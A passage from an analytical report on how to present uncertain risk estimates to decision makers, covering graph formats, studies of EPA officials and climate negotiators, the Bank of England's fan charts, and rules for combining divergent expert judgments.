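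Misreadings also matter most for low probabilities. Nearly all the available words are negative, which readers interpret least consistently, and laypeople take them to mean something closer to 50% than the author intended. Reading "likely" as 65% when the author meant 75% does little harm, but reading "very unlikely" as 5% when the author meant 0.1% overstates the risk fifty-fold. For anything below about 1%, the analyst should therefore give at least the order of magnitude as a number. A sentence such as "about 1 in 1,000 a year, and probably not more than 1 in 100" is short enough for any summary.

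Readers are wrong to let low confidence move the centre of the estimate for the attack that analysts put at 30%. For a tiny probability, however, some upward movement is correct, because a wide range pulls the average above the best guess, as it did for the engineer. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, adds that the chance of a calculation being wrong limits how low a probability it can justify. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. An analyst who writes "exceptionally unlikely, low confidence" leaves the official to work that out, so it is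 better to calculate the overall chance and report it.

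## Graphs and how officials have read them

A sentence can give an official a central estimate and its range. A graph can also show how the probability is spread across that range, and how much of it lies past the point where she would decide differently. This helps only if she reads the graph correctly, and few researchers have tested graphs on people who make such decisions.

### Six ways to draw one estimate

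The engineer's estimate for the untested machine (1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 10%) can illustrate most of the common displays.

An error bar is a dot with a line through it. Here the dot is at 1% and the line runs from 0.1% to 10%, so the official can see at once roughly where the true rate lies. The analyst has to say what the ends of the line mean, because some people draw a 95% range and others draw one standard error on each side, which makes the line about half as long.

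A box plot adds a box around the middle half of the probability. The engineer's box would run from about 0.4% to 2.6%, with a line across it at 1% and thinner lines, called whiskers, extending to 0.1% and 10%. Box plots are narrow, so an analyst can put ten side by side, and a reader can quickly see which option is highest or most uncertain. Conventions vary here too. The Institute of Medicine describes whiskers that reach the smallest and largest data points, and the climate negotiators discussed below saw a box that covered 90% of the estimates.

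A density curve is highest over the values the analyst thinks are most likely, so it is the quickest way to show what those values are and whether they form one cluster or two. The probability that the truth lies between two values is the area under the curve between them, and the curve's height at a single value is not a probability.

A cumulative curve rises from 0% to 100%, and its height at any value is the probability that the truth is at or below that value. It shows the chance of exceeding a threshold more directly than any other display. The engineer's curve is at 31% for a failure rate of 0.5%, so there is a 69% chance that the rate is higher and the expensive guard pays for itself.

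Officials often ask for a single safe level. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran EPA from 2001 to 2003, recalled her frustration with scientists who gave her a range, such as 5 to 25 parts per billion. "Please just tell me at which point you are safe," she would ask. Her complaint opens a chapter of *Making Regulatory Choices under Uncertainty*, a 2006 Resources for the Future study by Alan Krupnick and colleagues that criticized EPA's impact analyses. With a cumulative curve, Whitman could have decided how sure she wanted to be and read off the matching concentration.

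Analysts can also plot a dot for each estimate, such as one from each climate model or expert. Readers can then see whether the estimates agree and whether one or two are far from the rest, but not whether some deserve more weight or whether several come from models that share the same assumptions.

A fan chart shows a forecast over time. A single line traces the past, then opens into shaded bands, usually darkest in the middle, that widen further into the future. Its main use is to show how fast uncertainty grows.

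| Display | Question it answers fastest | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar | Roughly where is the true value? | What the ends of the line mean |
| Box plot | Which of several options is higher, or less certain? | Two separate clusters of likely values |
| Density curve | Which values are likeliest? | The average, unless the analyst marks it |
| Cumulative curve | How likely is the value to pass a threshold? | The average and the likeliest value |
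| Dots | Do the separate estimates agree? | Shared assumptions and differences in quality |
| Fan chart | How fast does uncertainty grow? | The exact probability of each band |

These displays also require different visual judgments. Resources for the Future cites a 1984 ranking by William Cleveland and Robert McGill of how accurately people judge quantities in graphs. People judge positions along a common scale well, and areas, shading and strength of colour poorly. Readers use position to read an error bar, a row of dots or a cumulative curve, but they have to judge area to get a probability from a density curve, and shading to get one from a fan chart. When researchers tested the cumulative curve, however, readers had more trouble with it than with almost any other display, although the ranking suggests it should be among the easiest to read.

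### Forty-nine educated readers

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, showed nine displays of an uncertain quantity to 49 well-educated people with little or no technical background. The displays included an error bar, a bar chart, a pie chart, a box plot with a dot at the average, a density curve and a cumulative curve. The others were variations on the density curve, such as a strip shaded more densely over more likely values. Participants estimated the average, the chance that the quantity would exceed a given value, and the chance that it would fall between two values. They did this first without help and then after a plain explanation of each display.

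According to the Institute of Medicine, readers estimated the average most accurately from the error bar and the box plot, which marked it. They did best on the probability questions with displays that contained the answers, such as the bar chart and the cumulative curve. People were most familiar with bar charts and pie charts, but familiarity had no relation to how sure they felt of their answers.

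Participants who used density curves to give a best estimate tended to choose the peak unless the average was marked. This does no harm with a symmetrical, single-peaked curve, where the peak and average coincide. But the engineer's belief, drawn on an ordinary scale, peaks at a failure rate of about 0.14% and averages about 2.6%. A reader who chose the peak would expect fewer than one failure a year from 500 machines, although the engineer's belief implies about thirteen.

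The cumulative curve has a similar weakness. Ibrekk and Morgan found that it could severely mislead some people about the average when they saw it alone. The curve doesn't mark the average, and its most obvious point, where it reaches 50%, is the median. For the engineer's belief, the median is 1%, well under half the average. They recommended printing a density curve and a cumulative curve together on the same horizontal scale, with the average marked on both, until better evidence appeared.

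This advice is sensible for an analyst with space for two graphs and a reader with time to study them. But in the same experiment, people who knew some statistics read the graphs no better than the rest, so an official's technical degree is a poor reason to skip the labels.

### What EPA's risk managers preferred

For *Communication of risk assessment information to risk managers*, Thompson and Bloom (2000) interviewed 30 air quality managers by telephone, 18 from local, state and regional offices and 12 from national ones. They then held a two-hour focus group with 11 senior EPA managers, who watched videotapes of the agency's own risk assessors presenting information.

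The managers wanted both numbers and descriptions, and information about the rest of the decision as well as the risk. They strongly preferred graphs that weren't too busy. According to Resources for the Future, they rated the density curve most favourably, though some would have liked a cumulative curve, which they weren't shown. Many found a tornado graph confusing. Its horizontal bars, stacked with the longest at the top, each show how much one uncertain input affects the result.

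These are preferences, and people can like a graph they misread. The managers most liked the kind of display that led readers in the 1987 experiment to mistake the peak for the average. Asking people only which graph they like would not reveal such mistakes.

Thompson and Bloom also showed the videotaped material to a class at the Harvard School of Public Health, and the students responded much as the managers had. Public health students resemble EPA's managers more than most experimental volunteers do, so this result doesn't show that students in general can stand in for officials.

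### Seven former officials and one hard choice

The most detailed study of senior American decision makers is the set of seven interviews in Resources for the Future's report. All seven had been assistant or deputy administrators of EPA at some time between 1989 and 2004. The interviewers gave each of them a mock briefing on the Clean Air Interstate Rule's cap on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to ozone and fine particles. The former officials could leave the cap alone or lower it by another 20% or 40%.

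The interviewers adjusted their figures to make the choice close. These were the estimates for 2025:

| | 20% cut | 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 254 (65 to 443) | 466 (122 to 810) |
| Cost | $710 million | $1,340 million |
| Benefits | $720 million ($255 to $1,184 million) | $1,351 million ($509 to $2,194 million) |
| Net benefits | $10 million (–$455 to $474 million) | $11 million (–$831 to $854 million) |

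The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The officials saw these figures in two tables, then a pie chart, a box plot, a density curve, a cumulative curve, and a chart of where the uncertainty came from. After each one, the interviewers asked the officials whether they now knew enough to choose.

All seven could read the tables easily. Several worked out a cost per life saved on the spot, which comes to about $2.8 million for the smaller cut and $2.9 million for the larger. Nearly all seemed more comfortable with this figure than with net benefits, which many felt combined too much in one number. Several were troubled that the costs had no range and said that, in their experience, cost estimates were often too high. This was a strong objection, because if both costs were 10% too high, the larger cut would be clearly ahead, with net benefits of about $145 million compared with $81 million for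 the smaller.

The pie charts showed the chance that each option's benefits would exceed its costs. This was about 53% for both, so the two charts looked almost identical. Some officials still said the charts gave them more confidence in their choice, and others found them too crude. Pie charts are probably more useful for showing the chance of a single serious outcome. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly drew a roulette wheel to show the chances of large climate changes under different policies.

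Several officials thought the box plot repeated the tables, perhaps partly because they had just seen the tables. A group that saw the box plot first might have valued it more.

Only one of the seven had seen a cumulative curve before. Most didn't find it helpful even after a detailed explanation, and the one who had seen it before said they would not show it to most decision makers. An analyst can still read the curve herself and, instead of printing it, write "there is a 69% chance that the guard pays for itself", which gives the official the most useful information on the curve.

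### The pull toward the middle

The officials liked the density curve best of the three standard graphs and found it intuitive and persuasive. Most also said it drew them toward the 20% cut, including some who chose another option. On the same axis, the curve for the 20% cut is a tall, narrow hill, while the curve for the 40% cut is low and wide, with a long tail over large losses. One official said the cumulative curve was more neutral because it did not push toward the middle option.

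Other studies have found similar effects. Resources for the Future cites an experiment by Siebenmorgen and colleagues in which people who saw an asset's past returns as a density curve judged the asset riskier than people who saw bar graphs. In another study, people were willing to pay more to reduce a risk when they saw a graph as well as the numbers. The Institute of Medicine describes a comparison of bar graphs about gum disease, in which readers were more cautious when the bars showed only the people who fell ill than when they also showed all 5,000 people at risk. These studies don't establish which graph is right, because no level of caution is objectively correct.

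Three of the seven chose the 20% cut. One chose to do nothing, citing the large uncertainty and net benefits close to zero. One chose the 40% cut, accepting the possible losses for the chance of very large health gains. Another narrowed the choice to the two cuts and said politics would decide. The seventh would have sent both cuts forward for review and recommended the larger.

Those who chose the 20% cut said that its range was narrower, that EPA could do more later, and that ecological benefits missing from the analysis would push the total above zero. The tables support their caution in a way that the density curves don't show. The largest sources of uncertainty, such as how strongly pollution raises the death rate and what a life saved is worth, affect both cuts alike. If the estimated benefits of both cuts are wrong by the same percentage, the 20% cut is never the worst option, though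 it is best only when the true benefits are between about 98.6% and 99.8% of the estimate. Doing nothing is best if the benefits are 5% lower than estimated, and the 40% cut is best if they are 5% higher.

Two overlapping hill-shaped curves look like two separate gambles, which hides the fact that one unknown decides between all three options. A clearer graph would put the size of the benefits along the bottom and draw a line for each option's net benefits, showing the official that the lines cross almost exactly at the best estimate. Resources for the Future reproduces a graph of this general kind, with the assumed value of a life along the bottom. An official reading such a graph would also see that a better estimate of the benefits could settle the choice, and might postpone the decision if such an estimate were due soon.

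### The chart of where the uncertainty came from

The last graph showed how much each of several inputs contributed to the uncertainty in net benefits. These included the effect of pollution on death rates, the value of a life saved, gas prices and population growth. Four of the seven officials found the graph very helpful, and in several interviews the officials asked about the sources of uncertainty before the interviewers reached it.

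One official said that knowing the source of the uncertainty would change what they did. If it came from population projections, they could choose the projection they thought most reasonable. "If it's coming from the science, I can't do much about that," they added. The two who found the chart unhelpful said they had already assumed that deaths and the value of a life were the biggest sources of uncertainty.

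Surprisingly, this chart did well although many of EPA's managers had found a tornado graph confusing. Both show which inputs matter most, so the difference may lie in the units. The officials' chart showed effects on net benefits in millions of dollars, while the bars of a tornado graph sometimes show correlation coefficients, which mean little to someone without statistical training. For the chemical plant spill, an analyst could mark the axis in dollars of expected clean-up cost.

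Such a chart can also fail to distinguish between inputs. The spill's three inputs have equally wide ranges, so their bars would be the same length, and the official could single out the retaining wall only from the evidence scores.

### What seven interviews cannot show

Even a clear majority of seven people is weak evidence about officials in general. If the seven were a random sample, six who had never seen a cumulative curve would fit a true share anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. Even 42% would make the curve a bad choice for a reader who may or may not know it. The four who found the chart of sources very helpful would fit a true share between about 18% and 90%, a range too wide to tell whether most officials would agree.

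Whether the density curve shifted support toward the middle option is also uncertain, because all seven saw it and there was no comparison group. They reported that it influenced them, but people can be wrong about what influences them. An experiment would show the curve to a randomly chosen half of a group. It would need about 95 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for the middle option from 40% to 60%. EPA has far fewer than 190 assistant and deputy administrators at any one time, and recruiting that many former ones would be hard. Analysts who brief such people will probably have to rely on small studies and on trying out drafts with the actual reader or her staff.

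The choice was also hypothetical, and the officials said it left out how large the problem was, what earlier rules had cost, which groups would bear the costs, and who opposed the plan. "The answer is not in these graphs," one said. One favoured the smaller cut but was tempted to propose the larger one, to leave room to bargain with the Office of Management and Budget. Another warned that a published range would give that office a low figure to focus on. A graph that helped an official privately could therefore weaken her position in the next meeting, and a mock briefing can't measure that effect.

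### Negotiators at the Paris climate conference

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment, which the EPA interviews lacked. The researchers interviewed 217 people in person at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. The group represented more than 100 countries, and about half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The researchers describe the others as policymakers too, but 84 of the 217 did not name a country they represented, and some wrote "University" or "None" instead. Some of them may have been advisers or observers who made no decisions.

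The interviewers first asked participants how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, or more than 4°C by 2100 if every country kept the emissions pledges it had made before the conference. Participants thought 2–3°C the most likely, closely followed by 3–4°C, and their median answer for staying below 2°C was 8%. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the other participants' answers.

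Next, each person saw one possible path for global emissions over the century and a graph of the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. The researchers assigned one of three versions of the graph at random. The simplest had a box covering the middle 90% of the models' estimates, with a line at the average. Another added dots for the models outside the box. The most detailed had a dot for every model. People then gave their four probabilities again for that emissions path.

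After seeing the graph, about 19% of participants adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved part of the way toward it, and 18% kept their earlier answers. On a scale where zero means two sets of probabilities match, participants' average distance from the forecast fell from 0.41 to 0.32, or by about a fifth. Their final answers were closer to their own earlier beliefs than to the forecast.

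By the researchers' main measure, showing dots for every model made answers roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move closer to the models. Adding dots only for the outlying models made no difference. People found all three graphs about equally credible, but rated the fullest one slightly more informative than the plainest (5.0 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale).

This is the best evidence that the design of a graph can change what policymakers believe. The effect appears when the researchers count how often answers moved closer to the models, but it isn't statistically significant when they measure how far the answers remained from the models overall. It also didn't appear for warming above 4°C, the outcome that an official planning for the worst case would care most about.

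The reader's job mattered about as much as the graph. Negotiators were roughly 10 to 14 percentage points less likely than the other people at the conference to move their answers closer to the models' forecast. People who were more confident in their first answers tended to stay further from it. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate to state beliefs that differ from their country's position, and that some people may have answered an easier question by judging the emissions path as well as the warming that would follow from it.

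A careful reader might reasonably stop a little short of adopting the models' forecast, because the models are not independent and a box that covers 90% of them doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of covering the truth. The researchers are therefore too strict in arguing that anyone without special knowledge should have adopted it. But this can't explain why negotiators adopted the forecast less fully than other people at the conference who saw the same graphs.

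### The students in Rotterdam

In May 2016 the team repeated the key parts of the experiment with MBA students from seven European business schools, who had spent months preparing for a simulated climate negotiation in Rotterdam. The main text of Bosetti and colleagues' paper reports 140 students, but the methods section and participant table report 113, which fits the statistical tables. The students were 25 years old on average, compared with 42 for the participants in Paris.

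The students began with similar beliefs but moved further toward the models, and about a quarter of them adopted the forecast almost exactly. They were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than the Paris group to revise their first answer toward the models. The format of the graph had no significant effect on them.

A designer who had tested the three graphs only on these students would have concluded that the dots didn't help. The students were much better prepared than the volunteers in most experiments, so the usual complaint that students don't know the subject can't explain the difference. They may have had less to gain from a better graph, since the plain box already moved many of them. However, the statistical test of whether the dots helped the Paris group more than the students gave a borderline result, and one of four versions of the test found no significant difference.

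The experiment measured beliefs, and participants' answers had no consequences. It can't show whether negotiators whose beliefs moved closer to the models would have bargained differently afterward.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets British interest rates, and the Bank used fan charts to publish the committee's forecasts. In July 2023, after large errors in its inflation forecasts, the Bank announced a review by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. He published the results in April 2024 as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024).

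Bernanke's eleventh recommendation, which Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* reproduces, was to eliminate the charts. Despite their "distinguished history", he thought they had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little that the Bank could not say more directly, and got little attention from the public. He wanted the Bank to describe the risks in words instead.

In its reply, the Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of his recommendations and conceded that fan charts had not been an effective way to communicate with the public about risks to the economy. It still saw value in them in principle, because they can compare current risks with the size of past errors and remind readers how wide the range of possible outcomes is. It planned to give less weight to a single central forecast and to add scenarios, each showing how the economy might develop if a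 particular risk came true. It left open whether scenarios could fully replace the charts, and promised an update by the end of 2024.

A fan chart shows how likely inflation is to fall within each band, but not what would cause that. A scenario can describe a possible cause, such as energy prices rising and wages following, but usually doesn't show how likely it is. An official choosing between policies needs both. The Bank could meet most of that need by printing a probability beside each scenario, even a rough one such as "about one chance in five".

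The Bank of England also expects scenarios to let committee members who disagree point to different ones. The committee has had to agree on one "best collective judgement", which tends to hide differences of view.

The case is weak evidence about how officials read fan charts. Bernanke and the Bank judged the charts mainly by whether the public paid attention to them, but a finance minister or committee member may get more from them. The width of the bands can also mislead expert readers. For much of the period after 1997, inflation was stable and the Bank's forecast errors were small. A fan based on those errors would have been too narrow for the shocks that followed, and readers could not have told this from its shape.

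### Logarithmic axes

Estimates of rare risks often don't fit on an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. On an axis from 0% to 10%, half of the probability in the engineer's estimate falls in the first tenth, between 0% and 1%, and 0.1% is almost indistinguishable from zero. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 0.1% to 1% is then as long as the step from 1% to 10%, and the engineer's whole range is visible.

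On a logarithmic scale, an error bar from 0.1% to 10% looks symmetrical around 1%, although the top of the range would add ten times as many failures as the bottom would remove. An official who gives the two sides equal weight will underestimate the average.

Changing the axis also moves the peak of a density curve. The height of the curve shows the probability per percentage point on an ordinary axis, and per factor of ten on a logarithmic axis. The engineer thinks there is a 7.5% chance that the rate is between 0.1% and 0.2%, and a 19% chance that it is between 1% and 2%. The higher range is two and a half times as likely but ten times as wide, so on an ordinary axis the curve is about four times as high over the lower range. On a logarithmic axis the two ranges have the same width, because each is a doubling, so the curve is higher over the higher range.

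A graph of the same belief peaks at 0.14% on an ordinary axis and at 1% on a logarithmic one. Officials who took the peak for the best estimate, as Ibrekk and Morgan's readers did, would give an answer about seven times higher with the logarithmic axis. Both answers would be well below the average of 2.6%. The former EPA officials and the Paris negotiators read ordinary axes, in dollars and degrees, so their responses don't show how officials would handle a logarithmic one.

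Bars are the worst choice for a logarithmic axis. The axis has no zero, so the analyst has to pick a starting point, and the length of every bar depends on it. A risk of 10% is a hundred times as large as a risk of 0.1%, but its bar is three times as long if the axis starts at 0.01% and only twice as long if it starts at 0.001%.

Dots and error bars avoid this problem because readers judge them by position. The analyst can also print the number of failures a year under the axis (0.5, 5 and 50 beneath 0.1%, 1% and 10%) and mark the average of thirteen failures with its own dot.

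## Showing disagreement among experts and its sources

Plotting estimates as a row of dots can show an official that experts disagree, and at the Paris conference a fuller set of dots shifted some people's beliefs. But the official still has to make one decision, so someone has to turn the estimates into advice, which analysts often do by averaging. When the estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the type of average can determine the decision without anyone noticing.

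Suppose a city plans to bury industrial waste above the aquifer that supplies its drinking water. Five experts estimate the chance that the waste will leak into the aquifer within fifty years at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. A leak would cost $100 million and a liner that would prevent it costs $5 million, so an official who wants to minimize expected cost should buy the liner if the chance of a leak is above 5%.

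### Four averages of the same five answers

| Rule | Result | Expected loss without the liner | Buy the liner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | $12.2 million | Yes |
| Median | 1% | $1 million | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.87% | $0.87 million | No |
| Pooled odds | About 1% | About $1 million | No |

The arithmetic mean of the five experts' estimates is 12.2%. The highest estimate makes up 82% of their sum, and the three lowest together make up less than 2%. If the most optimistic expert had said one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the mean would still be 12.2%.

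The main argument for averaging experts' estimates comes from decision theory. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), someone blindly picks one of five urns and draws a marble. Each urn holds 10,000 marbles, and the numbers of red ones are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. The chance of drawing red is 12.2%, the mean of the five proportions. An official faces the same problem if five experts give those proportions as their risk estimates and she finds the experts equally credible. If she uses a figure below the mean, she gives the optimists extra weight, which contradicts her belief that the experts are equally credible. If she finds some experts more credible, she should use a weighted mean.

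The median is the middle answer, however far away the others are. If the most worried expert raised his figure from 50% to 90%, the median would stay at 1% while the mean rose to 20.2%. This stability appeals to analysts who suspect that someone is exaggerating to sway the group. But the median of a small panel can jump when one member is absent. If the expert who said 0.01% had missed the meeting, the median of the other four would be 5.5%, and the official would buy the liner.

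To find the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the five figures and takes the fifth root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. It suits people who think an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and Rasmussen's reactor team used it to choose a value between extremes. If one expert answers zero, the result is zero. The rule is also inconsistent, because it gives a 0.87% chance that the waste will leak and an 85% chance that it will not, and these don't add up to 100%.

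Pooling the odds fixes that problem. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the five odds and converts it back to a probability, which here is 1.01%.

Statisticians who prefer this rule point out that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a soil test gives a result three times as likely at a site that will leak as at one that won't. All five experts should triple their odds. With pooled odds, the combined figure rises to about 3% whether the update comes before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, the combined figure is 20.7% if the experts update first and 29.5% if the analyst pools first.

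Defenders of the arithmetic mean reasonably reply that the soil test is also evidence about the experts, because those who expected a leak predicted the result better. The experts should therefore no longer have equal weight, and once the analyst adjusts the weights, the answer is 29.5% in either order.

Which rule is better depends largely on what the five answers represent. If they are rival theories and one of them is right, the urns are a fair comparison and the arithmetic mean follows. If the experts share roughly the same view of the geology and differ through random errors of judgment, one very high answer is probably a mistake, and it will distort the median or the pooled odds less than the arithmetic mean. An analyst who reports "an expert average of 1%" has made this choice for the official without telling her that another ordinary average is twelve times as high.

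### The case for keeping experts apart

David Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that combining them is seldom appropriate when experts disagree about how a system works. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If the city invited three more experts who had all trained under the same optimistic geologist, the average risk estimate would fall even though the ground under the site had not changed.

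Granger Morgan, who worked with Keith on a 1995 study of climate experts' judgments, takes a similar position. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he treats elicitation as a useful addition to other evidence when done well. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slides based partly on that paper, he explains that an elicitation, unlike an opinion poll, is meant to find the range of responsible judgments in a field. The analyst should therefore choose people who represent every major view, even one that few hold. An average over such a panel would partly reflect how the analyst chose its members.

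Morgan generally prefers to display the range of judgments. If experts have very different models of the science, he argues, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. He holds this preference most firmly when the estimates feed into another calculation whose output is not proportional to its input. Suppose one expert expects a flood 1 metre deep, another expects 3 metres, and the town's wall holds back 2. An analyst who enters the average depth will report no damage, although one of the two experts expects the town to flood. Running the calculation once for each expert and comparing the results is safer.

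*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, adds that large differences between experts can be useful because they may reveal different schools of thought. In such cases it may be best to analyse separately how each expert's judgment affects the result.

Reporting the experts' estimates separately has no drawback for the official when they all imply the same choice. If a basic liner cost $5,000, it would be worth buying at any chance above 0.005%, and even the most optimistic expert's figure is twice that. With the $5 million liner, the experts split three to two on whether it is worth buying, and she has to decide whom to believe. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that officials have no training in this, often don't know the people advising them, and are worse placed than the analysts to judge those people's credibility. The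 objection is strong if the analysts can judge credibility, but in the waste example they would first need some way to tell which of the five experts to trust.

### Weights that experts earn on test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way to do this, called the Classical Model. The analyst asks each expert to estimate the quantities of interest and other quantities in the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon know. Cooke and Goossens call these seed, or calibration, variables. For the waste site, they might be the speeds at which water moved through the clay at ten other sites.

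For each of ten questions with known answers, an expert gives a middle figure and a 90% range. If she judges her own knowledge well, about nine of the ten true values should fall inside her ranges, split about evenly around her middle figures. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that an expert with perfectly judged ranges would, by chance, do at least as badly as she did. An expert whose ranges capture nine of the true values, split about evenly, scores about 0.7, while one whose ranges capture only three, with misses on both sides, scores about 0.0001. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that uselessly wide ranges don't earn a high score, and it can drop experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. The combined estimate is a weighted arithmetic mean.

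One reason for such a test is that people, even in eminent groups, tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan points out that for over two decades the recommended range for the speed of light excluded the value that physicists accept today.

Cooke's critics have wondered whether differences in experts' scores are mostly luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested this on 49 studies by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel, which shows how much performance would vary by luck alone. Performance varied much more between the real experts. They also describe work that tested the weights on questions not used to set them, which guards against rewarding experts twice for the same answers.

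The method has also informed real decisions. It was a key aid throughout the 1995–2018 eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and analysts have applied it to aviation safety and the earthquake resistance of utilities. There is less evidence about many other details of elicitation. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which reviewed methods and ran its own experiments, found little empirical support for recommendations on almost every choice an analyst has to make.

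Weighting doesn't remove the problem in the waste example. Suppose the expert who said 1% does well enough on the test questions to get 60% of the weight, and the other four get 10% each. The combined figure is 6.6%, which still justifies the liner, and three-quarters of it comes from the most worried expert's estimate. If he fails the test and the other four count equally, the figure is 2.8%, and the liner isn't worth buying. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the combined figure depends mostly on how much weight the highest one gets.

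The test questions also have to resemble the question the experts are asked to judge. An expert's skill at estimating how fast water moves through clay is good evidence about her judgment of clay, but weaker evidence about her judgment of whether builders will construct the site properly. Morgan warns that in many subjects people have extensive knowledge that gives little basis for prediction, especially where the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. In those subjects, a good score on factual questions could make an expert's guess seem more reliable than it is.

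### EPA's twelve experts and two studies

EPA chose to keep its experts' judgments separate when it studied the effect of fine particles on deaths. The National Research Council had recommended in 2002 that the agency improve its estimates of health benefits, and EPA worked with the Office of Management and Budget on an elicitation that Roman and colleagues published in 2008. Interviewers asked twelve specialists how much a small change in the average annual concentration of particles would change the number of deaths among U.S. adults, and how uncertain they were.

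EPA's impact analyses labelled the experts A to L and printed a separate estimate of avoided deaths for each, alongside estimates based on published studies. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, the agency used the results in dozens of analyses in the 2000s and 2010s, including those for its 2006 and 2012 reviews of the particle standards.

An official who sees the twelve experts' estimates listed separately can check whether a rule would be worthwhile under every estimate or only some. If eleven of the twelve justified the rule, she would hardly need an average. But if the list identifies experts only by letter, she can't tell why one expert's estimate is low. That expert may doubt that particles cause the deaths, or may think the effect is weaker in clean air, and each doubt would call for different research. Twelve rows also take up a lot of space in a summary, where a short explanation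 of why some estimates are high and others low would help her more.

EPA warned readers not to average the results of its later pair of key studies. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning, an official with no basis for preferring either study should still treat the two as equally likely to be right. The disagreement made no difference to the 2024 soot standard because the estimated net benefits were positive under both studies, at $22 billion and $46 billion. If the rule had cost $30 billion more, one study would have implied a net loss of $8 billion and the other a net gain of $16 billion. The official would then have had to decide how to weigh the studies, and a warning against averaging would not have helped.

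### How people react when experts conflict

An official may learn that two experts each put a risk between 0.5% and 2%, or that one puts it at 0.5% and the other at 2%. The overall uncertainty is about the same, but people respond differently to the two cases.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources who agreed on a vague message to two equally believable sources who gave conflicting precise ones. They also thought the conflicting sources less credible. However, when the outcome was negative, preferences were split almost evenly. That weakens the finding for risk estimates, which nearly always concern bad outcomes. There is also no particular reason to think the participants resembled officials.

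The better evidence comes from insurance professionals, who set prices on uncertain risks for a living. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, gave American insurers a web questionnaire about a company covering 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire. Each damaged home would cost the company $100,000 in claims. The insurers read estimates of the yearly chance of damage from two modelling firms, in one of three forms:

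- both firms said 1%;
- both firms said between 0.5% and 2%;
- one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%.

The insurers then gave the lowest premium they would charge, leaving out administrative and other costs. For a one-year contract, they charged on average 25% to 30% more when the probability was uncertain than when both firms said 1%. When the firms disagreed, the insurers charged 8.5% more for flood, 13.9% more for hurricane and 8.3% less for fire than when the firms agreed on the range.

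Cabantous and colleagues interpret the higher premiums as aversion to ambiguity, but most of the increase could be explained by insurers simply averaging 0.5% and 2%, without any dislike of uncertainty. The researchers chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of those figures. The arithmetic mean is 1.25%, which would raise the fair premium from $1,000 to $1,250. That 25% increase is almost as large as the one the insurers charged.

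This doesn't explain the gap between conflict and shared vagueness, because the same two figures appear in both. Cabantous and colleagues predicted that insurers would attribute a shared range to the difficulty of the task and a conflict to incompetence in at least one adviser. The type of uncertainty did affect the explanations insurers gave. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that fire was different because insurers normally have plenty of data on house fires and so saw much less ambiguity in its probability.

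Analysts should explain why estimates conflict so that officials don't have to guess. If one firm models hurricanes from a century of records and another uses only recent decades, their estimates can differ without either firm being incompetent. An official who knows this has less reason to add a penalty for the disagreement itself.

People may also see conflict where there is hardly any. Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, tested 395 adults and found that they saw conflict even between two ranges with the same midpoint, such as 40% to 60% and 45% to 55%. Two experts who give these ranges agree on the best estimate and differ only in how sure they are. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found that people gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty, so an official who reads five opinions without explanation may lean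 toward the most confident expert.

### What the president heard about bin Laden

In spring 2011, American intelligence analysts debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser reconstruct the discussion from published accounts. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or even 30%.

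President Obama reportedly complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and he concluded that the odds were about even. In an interview a week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" (quoted in WUSF, 2014).

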